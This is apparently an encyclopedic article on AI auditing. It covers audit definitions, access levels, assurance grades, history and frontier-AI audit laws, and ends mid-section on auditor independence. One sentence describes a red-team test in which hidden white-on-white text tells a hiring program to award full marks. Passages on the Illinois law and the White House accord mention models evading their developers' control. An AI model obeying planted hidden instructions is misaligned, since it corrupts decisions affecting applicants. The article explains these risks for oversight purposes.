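# AI auditing in practice: how audits are done, who does them, what makes them possible and what limits them

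## What an AI audit is and how it differs from other checks

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria. The auditor gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion that other people can rely on. Companies order audits to satisfy a law or reassure a customer, regulators use them to check compliance, and academics and journalists carry out their own, sometimes against the company's wishes. The practice is young compared with accounting, which has had professional bodies since the nineteenth century. AI auditors have few agreed methods, and people in the field still disagree about what counts as an audit.

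### The parts of an audit

Suppose a software firm called Harrow sells a program that reads job applications and scores each one from 0 to 100. A supermarket chain buys the program and interviews everyone who scores at least 70. Some applicants suspect that the program marks women down, so the chain hires an auditor to find out.

The chain is the auditee, the organisation whose system or practices the auditor examines. Auditing Harrow instead would lead to different questions. The auditor also needs criteria, which are the laws, standards, policies or claims used to judge the evidence. Here the criterion is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment practice that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. The evidence is the chain's own records, which show that 300 of 1,000 male applicants (30%) and 210 of 1,000 female applicants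 (21%) reached the cut-off. Dividing 21% by 30% gives an impact ratio of 0.70. Since this is below 0.80, the auditor concludes that the program, as the chain uses it, fails the criterion, and writes up the finding for applicants, a trade union or a regulator.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit roughly as a qualified party examining an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets applicable standards. The idea that the conclusion must serve someone other than the audited organisation comes from accountancy. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work outside financial statements, refers to the confidence of "intended users other than the responsible party" (quoted in IAS Plus, *IAASB issues standard on a broad range of assurance engagements*).

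*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), a review of the field, adds two conditions. The baseline must exist before the audit starts, so an auditor who calculated 0.70 and then looked for a threshold would break the rule. The auditor must also be operationally independent of the people being audited, even if both work for the same company. The criteria for a "qualified" auditor are less settled. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still calling for a scheme to accredit auditors of the largest AI developers.

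### Checks that resemble an audit

Calculating the 0.70 was an evaluation, the term Brundage and colleagues use for any activity that measures or describes properties of a model, a system or the organisation running it. An audit goes further than an evaluation because the auditor must also judge whether the number is good enough, by a standard that others could look up. Audits usually involve verification too, which means confirming a particular claim, such as the promise in Harrow's brochure that the program never receives an applicant's name.

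A benchmark is a narrower kind of evaluation that scores a system on a fixed set of test items, usually automatically. Harrow might run its program on 5,000 old applications that experienced recruiters have graded, and advertise 91% agreement with their grades. Buyers could use that figure to compare Harrow with its rivals, but it gives them no information about the women who applied to this supermarket. If those recruiters preferred men, high agreement would be a bad sign. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that people sometimes say "AI evaluation" when they mean only benchmarks.

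Red-teamers attack the system. One of them might hide a line of white text on a white page, telling the program to award full marks, and see whether the score jumps. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition of red-teaming as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, typically in a controlled setting and with the developer's collaboration. It also reports no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of these exercises. A successful attack on Harrow's program proves that a weakness exists, but not how often real applicants exploit it. Without criteria, nobody can say how many successful attacks are too many.

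An impact assessment describes the effects a system might have in the future. Before signing the contract, the chain's personnel department might list the people the system could disadvantage, such as parents returning from a career break or applicants writing in a second language, and describe what it would do for them. Organisations usually write these assessments themselves. A year later, an auditor could use the assessment as evidence and check whether the chain did what it had promised.

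Certification ends in a mark or certificate that the product carries afterwards. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes certification under the European Union's AI Act. For certain high-risk systems, a "notified body", an independent organisation designated by a member state, examines the technical documentation and development procedures and decides whether the system conforms. Much of that work is auditing, but the certificate shows only that the system passed. A buyer who sees the mark on Harrow's program cannot tell from it how narrowly the program passed or what Harrow has changed since.

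### Who the auditor works for

An internal auditor is an employee of the auditee. A contracted auditor comes from an outside firm that the auditee hires, and an independent auditor has no contract with the auditee. "Third-party audit" covers any audit by an outside body, whether or not the auditee pays for it. Published work uses these terms inconsistently, which can mislead people who read several papers. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, count contracted auditors as internal, while Verma and colleagues count them as external.

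| Who examines Harrow's program | Plain description | Birhane and colleagues | Verma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrow's own audit team | internal | internal | internal |
| An audit firm that Harrow hires | contracted | internal | external |
| A newspaper or university group | independent | external | external |

Under the contract-based definition, even the "independent auditors" that the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to hire are internal. This classification makes clear that the platforms choose and pay their auditors. Harrow's own team can open any file, but Verma and colleagues observe that the results of internal audits rarely reach outsiders. A newspaper can publish whatever it finds, but it may have to rely on submitting fake applications, and Birhane and colleagues add that such outside auditors risk retaliation from the company.

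### What the auditor examines, and how far inside

An auditor can examine a model, a system or an organisation. Harrow's model is the trained component that turns an application into a score. The system is the model and everything around it, including the software that extracts text from a PDF, the cut-off of 70 and the screen on which a recruiter sees the result. The impact ratio of 0.70 is a property of the system, because it depends on the cut-off. If the chain had interviewed everyone who scored above 50, the same model with the same scores might have passed.

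At the level of the organisation, the auditor looks at how Harrow tests an update before release, who may overrule a failed test, and what happens to complaints. Mökander distinguishes narrow audits, which focus on a system's outputs for different inputs, from broad ones, which cover the provider's development processes and quality management. A narrow audit can show that women score lower, but the auditor will probably need a broad one to learn why. For example, Harrow may never have tested the program on part-time work histories. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to examine one part and draw a conclusion about the whole.

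How much an auditor can find out also depends on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels of access, using terms from security and software testing. With black-box access, the auditor can submit applications to Harrow's program and read the scores, for instance by sending the same CV once as Emily and once as Edward. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities from which the program derives a score. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the full model, including its weights (the numbers it acquired in training), and can train it further to see what changes.

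Casper and colleagues add their own category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including training data, code, documentation and internal test findings. For a hiring tool, this could easily be the most useful kind of access. If it showed that Harrow trained its model on ten years of appointments at firms that mostly hired men, the auditor would know to check first for bias against women.

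Papers also draw these boundaries differently. Brundage and colleagues include training data in white-box access, so a report that says only "white-box" leaves readers unsure whether the auditor looked at those old appointments. Casper and colleagues conclude that readers need to know an auditor's access and methods to interpret the results properly.

Access is of little use without records. Verma and colleagues use "auditability" for the conditions that let an outsider assess a system, such as logs, documentation and traceable data, and they distinguish it from explainability. An auditor with complete logs can check the pattern of scores from Harrow's model against the four-fifths rule even if nobody can explain why the model gave a particular applicant 64.

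### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurance is the justified confidence that an audit gives its readers, and accountants recognise two grades, limited and reasonable. For limited assurance, the auditor of the hiring tool might interview Harrow's engineers, read their test summaries and check that the figures are consistent. The auditor would then word the conclusion negatively, saying that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the tool breaks the four-fifths rule. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would draw a fresh sample of applications, recalculate the ratio and compare the data with the chain's personnel records, and could then state positively that the tool meets the rule. The glossary of the international auditing handbook, *2009 Auditing Handbook A005 Glossary* (2009), describes the aim of reasonable assurance as reducing the risk of a wrong conclusion to "an acceptably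 low level".

Even the higher grade of assurance leaves some risk, which readers of audits tend to forget. Brundage and colleagues borrow the accountants' term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the more modest job that auditors take on. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the biggest developers, the second of which corresponds to reasonable assurance.

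### From account books and fake CVs to frontier developers

The word "audit" came to AI from two sources, one of which is the checking of accounts. Mökander traces the term to the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, which in Roman times meant an official examination of spoken accounts. The modern history starts in 1844, when the British Joint Stock Companies Act required directors to issue audited financial statements to investors, who had no other good way of holding professional managers to account. Safety audits grew out of the dangerous factories of the same period. In the 1980s, financial auditors began to assess how a company manages its risks, as well as whether its past transactions were in order. Audits of AI companies' procedures follow much the same pattern. Mökander also cites a more critical view from Michael Power (*The Audit Society*), who calls financial auditing a "ritual of verification"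 that mainly produces comfort.

Since the 1950s, social scientists have used "audit" in a quite different sense, for field experiments meant to detect discrimination rather than to reassure. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes the classic design, in which two testers who are alike in everything except, say, ethnicity approach the same landlord. The researchers repeat this many times to see whether the treatment differs. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan ran a version by post, answering job adverts with invented CVs. CVs with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than similar ones with black-sounding names.

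In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed auditing algorithms in the same way. Kun lists their designs, which range from reading the code directly to having real or simulated users interact with a platform and recording how it treats them. Researchers later built virtual users to query search engines and tested online advertising for discrimination. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, and reported that it was biased against defendants of colour. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that face-classification systems were far more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women.

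The accountants' sense of "audit" returned once companies and lawmakers took an interest in auditing AI. In 2021 the drug company AstraZeneca hired an outside auditor to compare its use of AI with its own published ethics principles, and New York City enacted a law requiring bias audits of hiring software.

The newest branch of AI auditing covers frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. In early 2024 Casper and colleagues found that outside audits of these models were voluntary and, as far as the public knew, had mostly given auditors little access beyond querying the model. By January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were arguing for audits of whole companies that would include staff interviews and governance records as evidence. Illinois followed in July with the first American law requiring third-party audits of large AI developers. According to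 the law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, treats this requirement as a shift from describing safety procedures to demonstrating that they work as intended, and compares it with the platform audits under the Digital Services Act.

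### What the literature covers, and the argument over the word

Most scholarship on AI auditing is about how audits should be done. Mökander sorts the literature into work that argues for audits, work that builds procedures and tools, work that applies them to real systems, and a small body of research on whether audits work. In 2023 that last group consisted mainly of theoretical critiques. Mökander judged that empirical research had not yet supported either the complaints about auditing or the benefits its supporters claimed.

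Reviewers since then have counted more, but their results depend on where they looked. Birhane and colleagues gathered 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms, consultancies and civil society groups. They found that only some of the audits led to consequences such as a recall, a redesign or a ban. Their academic sample comes from computing and related conferences, so it leaves out the economics and sociology journals where the CV experiments are usually published. Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki (2024), in *Ethics-based AI auditing*, cover only audits against ethical principles. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on audits that cover the wider system as well as the model, and found that 65.5% of the documents proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one.

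A review by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland, covers 78 articles, 21 documents from industry associations and standards bodies, and policy from 20 countries. The review's abstract appears in beSpacific's *Global Approaches to Auditing Artificial Intelligence*. IPIE (2024) called for a mix of internal, external and community auditors and for better access to developers' data and documentation. It also found that most audits took place in North America and Europe and examined effects there, although the same systems affect people elsewhere. In a follow-up, *Towards A Global AI Auditing Framework* (2025), IPIE concluded that current audits rarely involve independent auditors or provide sufficient evidence.

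In *Challenges of AI Auditing*, Tanrıverdi, Taşkın and Metin (2026) collected 34 main challenges from the literature and merged repeats to get 27. They assigned 12 to technology, 6 to organisation and 9 to environment, which in the framework they use means the world outside the organisation, including its regulators. In Harrow's case, a model that nobody can explain would belong under technology, missing test records under organisation, and the lack of an agreed standard under environment. The study is still in progress. Its figures count distinct problems in published papers, so they don't measure how much trouble each category causes auditors. The categories are also partly a matter of taste. Verma and colleagues use four, with a separate one for tools and methods.

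Some of the dispute over the word "audit" is about scope. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, prefers "AI audit" to "algorithmic audit" because "algorithmic audit" can suggest that the auditor only queries an algorithm. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) calls red-teaming "a form of AI auditing". Birhane and colleagues use a much stricter definition, which requires an identified target, stated expectations and the aim of holding somebody accountable. They excluded studies that measured fairness in the abstract.

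Mökander points out that without a shared meaning of "audit", outsiders can hardly verify a claim that a system "has been audited". Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that current approaches can even do harm, with internal audits easily turning into "safety-washing", a show of safety for the public. On the loosest usage, Harrow could pay two people to attack its program for an afternoon and truthfully advertise it as audited, while the supermarket chain would probably assume that somebody had checked how many women get through.

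## What requires or encourages a company to be audited

Few laws require a company to have its AI audited, and the ones that exist are narrow. If the supermarket chain recruits in New York City, a city law requires it to get a bias audit before it uses Harrow's program. The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms pay for an audit every year. In most of the United States, Harrow itself has no duty to be audited, and it would probably order an audit only if a customer insisted. Frontier developers have been in much the same position, but that is changing with an Illinois law whose audit duty begins in 2028 and a voluntary agreement with the White House whose first deadline is 31 December 2026.

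### Illinois SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The Act covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one is a frontier developer, and it counts as a "large" one if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must retain an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

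The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which is mostly about the developer's "frontier AI framework", its written procedure for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover discrimination by a biased hiring tool.

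The company must publish its framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it manages the risks of models it uses only internally. Before releasing a new model, the company must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments.

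An audit against these requirements is a compliance audit, which a developer could pass with a dangerous model. The Act requires the company to set capability thresholds but lets it choose the levels. For example, a company might promise in its framework to add security once a model can guide a novice through four of the five stages of a hazardous procedure. The auditor can check that the company ran the test and tightened security when a model reached four, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the threshold should have been two. The audit comes closest to judging quality in its "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has put senior staff in charge and given them real power.

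The company chooses and pays the auditor, so this is a contracted auditor, although the Act calls the audit independent. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. The company may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on the premises or restricting note-taking.

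The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and set out the method and the information reviewed. It must also name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and be signed by the lead auditor. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The company may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and why. Officials who ask for the report also get it "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted copies they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some.

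A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. Only the attorney general can sue. An unfavourable audit report is not itself a violation, but failing to follow the framework is, so a report that documents a serious deviation could provide the evidence for a case.

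The duty to publish a framework and the duty to retain an auditor start on the same day, so the first auditors may have only a short record of compliance with the Illinois rules to examine. The Act also sets no deadline for the auditor's report.

A developer can satisfy the Illinois law by complying with federal rules instead, if the state has designated those rules as substantially equivalent. The federal rules would have to require third-party audits at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois. A voluntary agreement would probably not qualify.

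### California and New York

Illinois modelled much of its Act on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds and list almost the same framework topics. Neither California nor New York requires an audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms.

The California law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), comes closest to requiring an audit through two disclosure duties. A large developer must describe in its framework its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must summarise in its transparency report for each new model how far third-party evaluators were involved. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains much the same two duties. On a plain reading, a developer could fulfil the second duty by reporting that no third-party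 evaluators were involved.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | no | no | yes |
| Time allowed for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
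| Who receives the incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | an office in the Department of Financial Services | emergency management agency and attorney general |

Lawmakers in California and New York considered requiring audits but dropped the idea. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) traces the New York version to a memo by the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, who wanted every developer to have a safety plan and a third party to review it. As introduced, the bill would have made large developers retain auditors and submit yearly reports to the attorney general. An amendment removed this before Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that aligned most of the remaining text with California's law. The final Act lets the new state office write rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", which does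 not clearly cover audits.

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, but not until 2030. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the delay was meant to give "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. Legislators have since addressed the auditors themselves in AB 1405 and SB 813, which provide for a state register and for standards.

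*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, describes how the law is meant to work without audits. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify what they disclose. This approach depends on officials having the skill and information to do so. The report concludes that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", which suggests that the state's ability to verify disclosures has not yet caught up with the trust it places in companies.

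### Europe: self-assessment for most high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act reaches many more companies than the American state laws because it applies based on what a system is used for, regardless of the developer's size. Software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements in areas such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

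Under Article 43 of the Act, the provider assesses itself for most of the listed uses, including recruitment. It reviews its own quality management system and technical documentation, then signs a declaration that the product conforms. Harrow could therefore sell its program to a supermarket in Lyon without any outsider having examined it. Providers of biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces, may choose between self-assessment and assessment by a notified body if they have fully applied European standards or specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise they must use a notified body. AI in products that already have their own approval procedure, such as medical devices, goes through that procedure, which often involves an outside assessor.

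The provider carries out the assessment before the system goes on sale and repeats it after any substantial modification. Where a notified body is involved, it also audits the quality management system periodically, and its certificates last no more than four years for the listed uses or five for regulated products. The provider keeps the documentation for ten years and must show it to national authorities on request. Customers and job applicants have no general right to read it. Providers that break their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

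None of this applies yet. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, these rules don't require Harrow to do even the self-assessment.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Companies that provide the most capable ones, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must evaluate them and reduce the risks they find. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models in addition to their own testing. They may skip the outside evaluation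 if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one.

This is an evaluation and not an audit, because the outside evaluators don't have to conclude whether the company follows the Code. The Commission's AI Office judges that, using a report the company submits on each model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for failing to meet the underlying duties, but not for breaching the Code itself.

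### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now owned by SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.

The two-page document describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The company sets up controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, covering risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent "external auditor or evaluator" also assesses them. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems. Large companies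 manage financial and security risks in much the same way. The design is sensible in principle, but everyone who receives the findings works for the company or sits on its board.

The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

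The September text set no deadlines for the four commitments, but officials and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December. According to a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it plans to put technical controls in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

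The sequence is a little odd, since the companies will hire auditors in December, a month before they have to settle the minimum standards for the controls. An auditor could wait for the standards before starting the audit. But the companies will write those standards, so an auditor who accepts them as the criteria will be checking each developer against rules the developer chose for itself. Illinois's SB 315 has a similar weakness, though it at least prescribes what the framework must cover and makes the company publish it.

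Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with very different rigour, one by giving a team of specialists six months and the other by hiring the consultants who designed its controls. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from strict qualifications, but readers of the first audit reports will still need answers to these questions.

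### Customers and insurers

Most AI companies are too small for the Illinois law to cover and have made no commitments to the White House. If they are audited, it will often be because a customer's purchasing department has asked for it. The supermarket chain could require Harrow by contract to commission a yearly audit of selection rates, hand over the full report and refund part of its fee if the impact ratio drops below 0.80. The customer would then set the criteria and the penalty, which a legislature would otherwise set.

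Many business customers of American software companies already ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines how a service provider protects its clients' data. Desai reports that the American accountants' institute, the AICPA, and the company AIUC now offer SOC 2 together with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents with technical tests every quarter. The retesting matters because a vendor may replace the model inside its product several times between yearly audits. Desai also advises buyers to find out which safeguards the assessor examined and what the assessor left out, since a favourable report with a narrow scope can look like approval of the entire product.

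Customers have the most reason to demand an audit when they would suffer from the failure it checks for. A supermarket that might be sued for discrimination has good reason to pay for a bias audit. It has much less reason to pay for a test of whether its customer-service chatbot's language model could help somebody build a weapon, because the victims would mostly be other people. Public bodies that buy AI could address these wider risks in their contracts, and their orders may be large enough to influence suppliers.

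Insurance could have a similar effect. AIUC (the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company) is based on the idea that insurers will cover AI agents more readily once somebody has tested them against a standard. Suppose, with invented figures, that Harrow pays $60,000 a year for insurance against discrimination claims, and its insurer offers the same cover for $40,000 to companies that pass an audit. Passing an audit that costs $15,000 would then save Harrow $5,000, even if no law required the audit.

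For that to work, the insurer must know that companies which pass the audit make fewer claims. Insurers usually learn this from years of past losses, and AI agents are too new to have produced many. Insurance also suits the largest risks poorly, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. A developer with $2 billion in assets has little financial reason to insure against a disaster that would cost $50 billion. For now, the case for insurance is mostly an argument about incentives, and there is little evidence of how many audits insurance has produced.

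### The dispute over mandatory audits

Supporters of mandatory audits first point to the conflict of interest in self-reporting. A developer that designs its own tests, runs them and writes the summary has many chances to make itself look good, even without lying. The New York legislature made a related complaint, finding that "not all developers are providing information that is consistent and sufficient". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that outside assessors could bring a wider range of expertise. Voluntary audits only partly solve the problem of self-reporting, because the companies with the most to hide have the strongest reasons to refuse them.

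*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, draws an analogy with accounting. It argues that audit firms stake their reputations on the accounts they sign, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. Its collapse frightened other auditors, but Enron's investors had already relied on the audits and lost their money. Accounting also had agreed rules for deciding whether a company's books were wrong.

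The lack of agreed auditing standards is probably the best argument against mandatory audits of frontier developers at present. SB 315 tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but it is hard to say what those are for frontier AI. The Transparency Coalition names only one generally recognised framework for AI risk management, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and it is voluntary and under revision. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that researchers still find it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. If a legislature wrote today's tests into law, companies could have to spend years improving their scores on the wrong tests. Ziosi presents this as a dilemma, because waiting for better evidence could expose the public to serious harm.

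The Illinois law partly addresses this objection. Its auditors check whether a company did what it promised, which they can do with test logs, emails and interviews even while scientists disagree about the tests. The law also leaves about eighteen months between signature and the first audits. That is enough time to hire people, though it may be too short for a profession to agree on methods. California's abandoned draft would have allowed until 2030. However, readers of an Illinois audit learn only whether the developer kept its promises, and may still not know whether those promises were any good. If the public takes such a report as proof of safety, mandatory audits could lead to more of the "safety-washing" that Manheim and colleagues fear from internal audits.

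The cost objection is weaker in Illinois, because only companies with more than $500 million in revenue have to pay. It is stronger in the market for ordinary AI products, where Desai worries that assurance could be too expensive for smaller firms. A start-up with ten employees could lose a contract to a bigger rival that makes a worse product but can afford the certificate. Desai proposes matching the requirements to the risk, so that a tool for summarising meetings would need a much lighter check than one for rejecting job applicants.

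Critics also fear that audit rules will entrench the largest developers. The revenue threshold works against this by putting the burden only on big companies, but it therefore exempts a young laboratory with a powerful model and few customers, even though that model could be just as dangerous as one from OpenAI or Google. California's legislature acknowledged this gap in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation might then be necessary.

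Large firms could gain a less visible advantage by writing the rules. Mascellino reports that the six signatories to the White House accord will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. If Congress did that, smaller competitors would be audited against standards that their six biggest rivals had written and already built their procedures around.

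## Choosing the auditor and protecting independence

Under the Illinois law and the White House accord, a developer picks its own auditor, and so does the supermarket chain that wants Harrow's program checked. The chain could give the job to its internal audit department, to an accounting firm or to a company that specialises in bias audits. It could also open its records to a university group. Each of these would see different evidence and depend on somebody different for its money. The usual arrangements look like this, though contracts vary a good deal:

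| Who does the work | What they can see | What they can publish | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | almost everything, including code and colleagues | what the employer allows | the auditee |
| Accounting or certification firm | records, procedures and staff within an agreed scope | an opinion or certificate; the client usually controls the full report | the auditee |
| Specialist company | whatever the contract grants, sometimes code | whatever the contract allows | the auditee or its customer |
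| Non-profit evaluator | anything from public models to internal tools | usually its conclusions, sometimes with redactions | donors, sometimes developers |
| Government institute | what developers agree to share or the law compels | what those agreements and official secrecy allow | taxpayers |
| Academics | public systems, occasionally company data | anything, unless they signed an agreement | universities and research funders |
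| Journalists | public systems, leaks and court records | anything they can defend in court | readers, advertisers and donors |
| Affected users | their own results | their own experience | usually nobody |

Internal auditors are well placed to get faults fixed, and the public occasionally hears about it. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) gives the example of Amazon, which made headlines in 2018 for abandoning a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

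When a company hires an auditor, their contract determines what the public can learn from the audit. HireVue, which sells candidate-screening software, hired the specialist company ORCAA to assess its documentation and interview people inside and outside the firm. HireVue then put the report behind a non-disclosure agreement, and critics accused it of misrepresenting the results. Its competitor pymetrics let contractors examine its code and test it on deliberately biased data, and the contractors presented their full method and results at an academic conference. Many researchers still signed an open letter objecting that pymetrics was marketing the study as a "third-party audit" when the company had funded it and several employees had co-written it.

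Non-profits have become the best-known evaluators of frontier models, although they have not always wanted to be called auditors. METR, which measures what these models can do and how dangerous they are, wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar testing with public funding. It needs developers' agreement for access, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

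Users can notice faults that professionals didn't think to look for. After users complained that Twitter's software cropped photographs in a biased way, the company released the code at a hacking conference in 2021 and offered cash prizes for demonstrations of harm. A job applicant rejected by Harrow's program would find it much harder to spot a fault, because applicants don't see each other's scores.

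### The field in 2022 and since

Costanza-Chock and colleagues made the first attempt to count the people involved in AI auditing. They catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations, including campaigners, researchers and regulators as well as auditors. They also surveyed 152 people and interviewed 10 leaders in the field, one of whom, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, said that AI auditing "isn't really a thing at this point". Only 56 of the survey's respondents (37%) had personally taken part in an audit, so the survey is better evidence of what interested people thought than of how auditors worked. Of those 56 respondents, 12 described themselves as internal auditors, 16 as contracted and 11 as independent, and people could choose more than one role.

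"Who Audits the Auditors?" recommended compulsory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of the main findings for peer review, and evaluation or accreditation of auditors. It also recommended that companies tell people when algorithms are used to make decisions about them, and that auditors involve the people most likely to be harmed. Parts of this have since become law in some places. Illinois will require audits of large frontier developers, and California will register auditors from 2029. No law yet requires AI auditors to pass a competence examination, as accountants must.

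The other big change is the amount of money available. In 2022 the typical audit was of a hiring tool or a face-recognition system, and the typical specialist auditor was a small consultancy. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. A month later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Internal teams have fared worse. The 2022 study listed Twitter's machine-learning ethics team among its examples, and Elon Musk laid off most of that team later that year, after buying the company.

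### How auditors lose their independence

Suppose an audit firm charges Harrow $15,000 a year and expects to keep the contract for five years (the figures are invented). If the firm fails Harrow's program in the first year and Harrow leaves, the firm loses $60,000 in later fees. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result, but Harrow can still pay the agreed fee in full and not renew. A firm that also sells Harrow advice could lose that income too.

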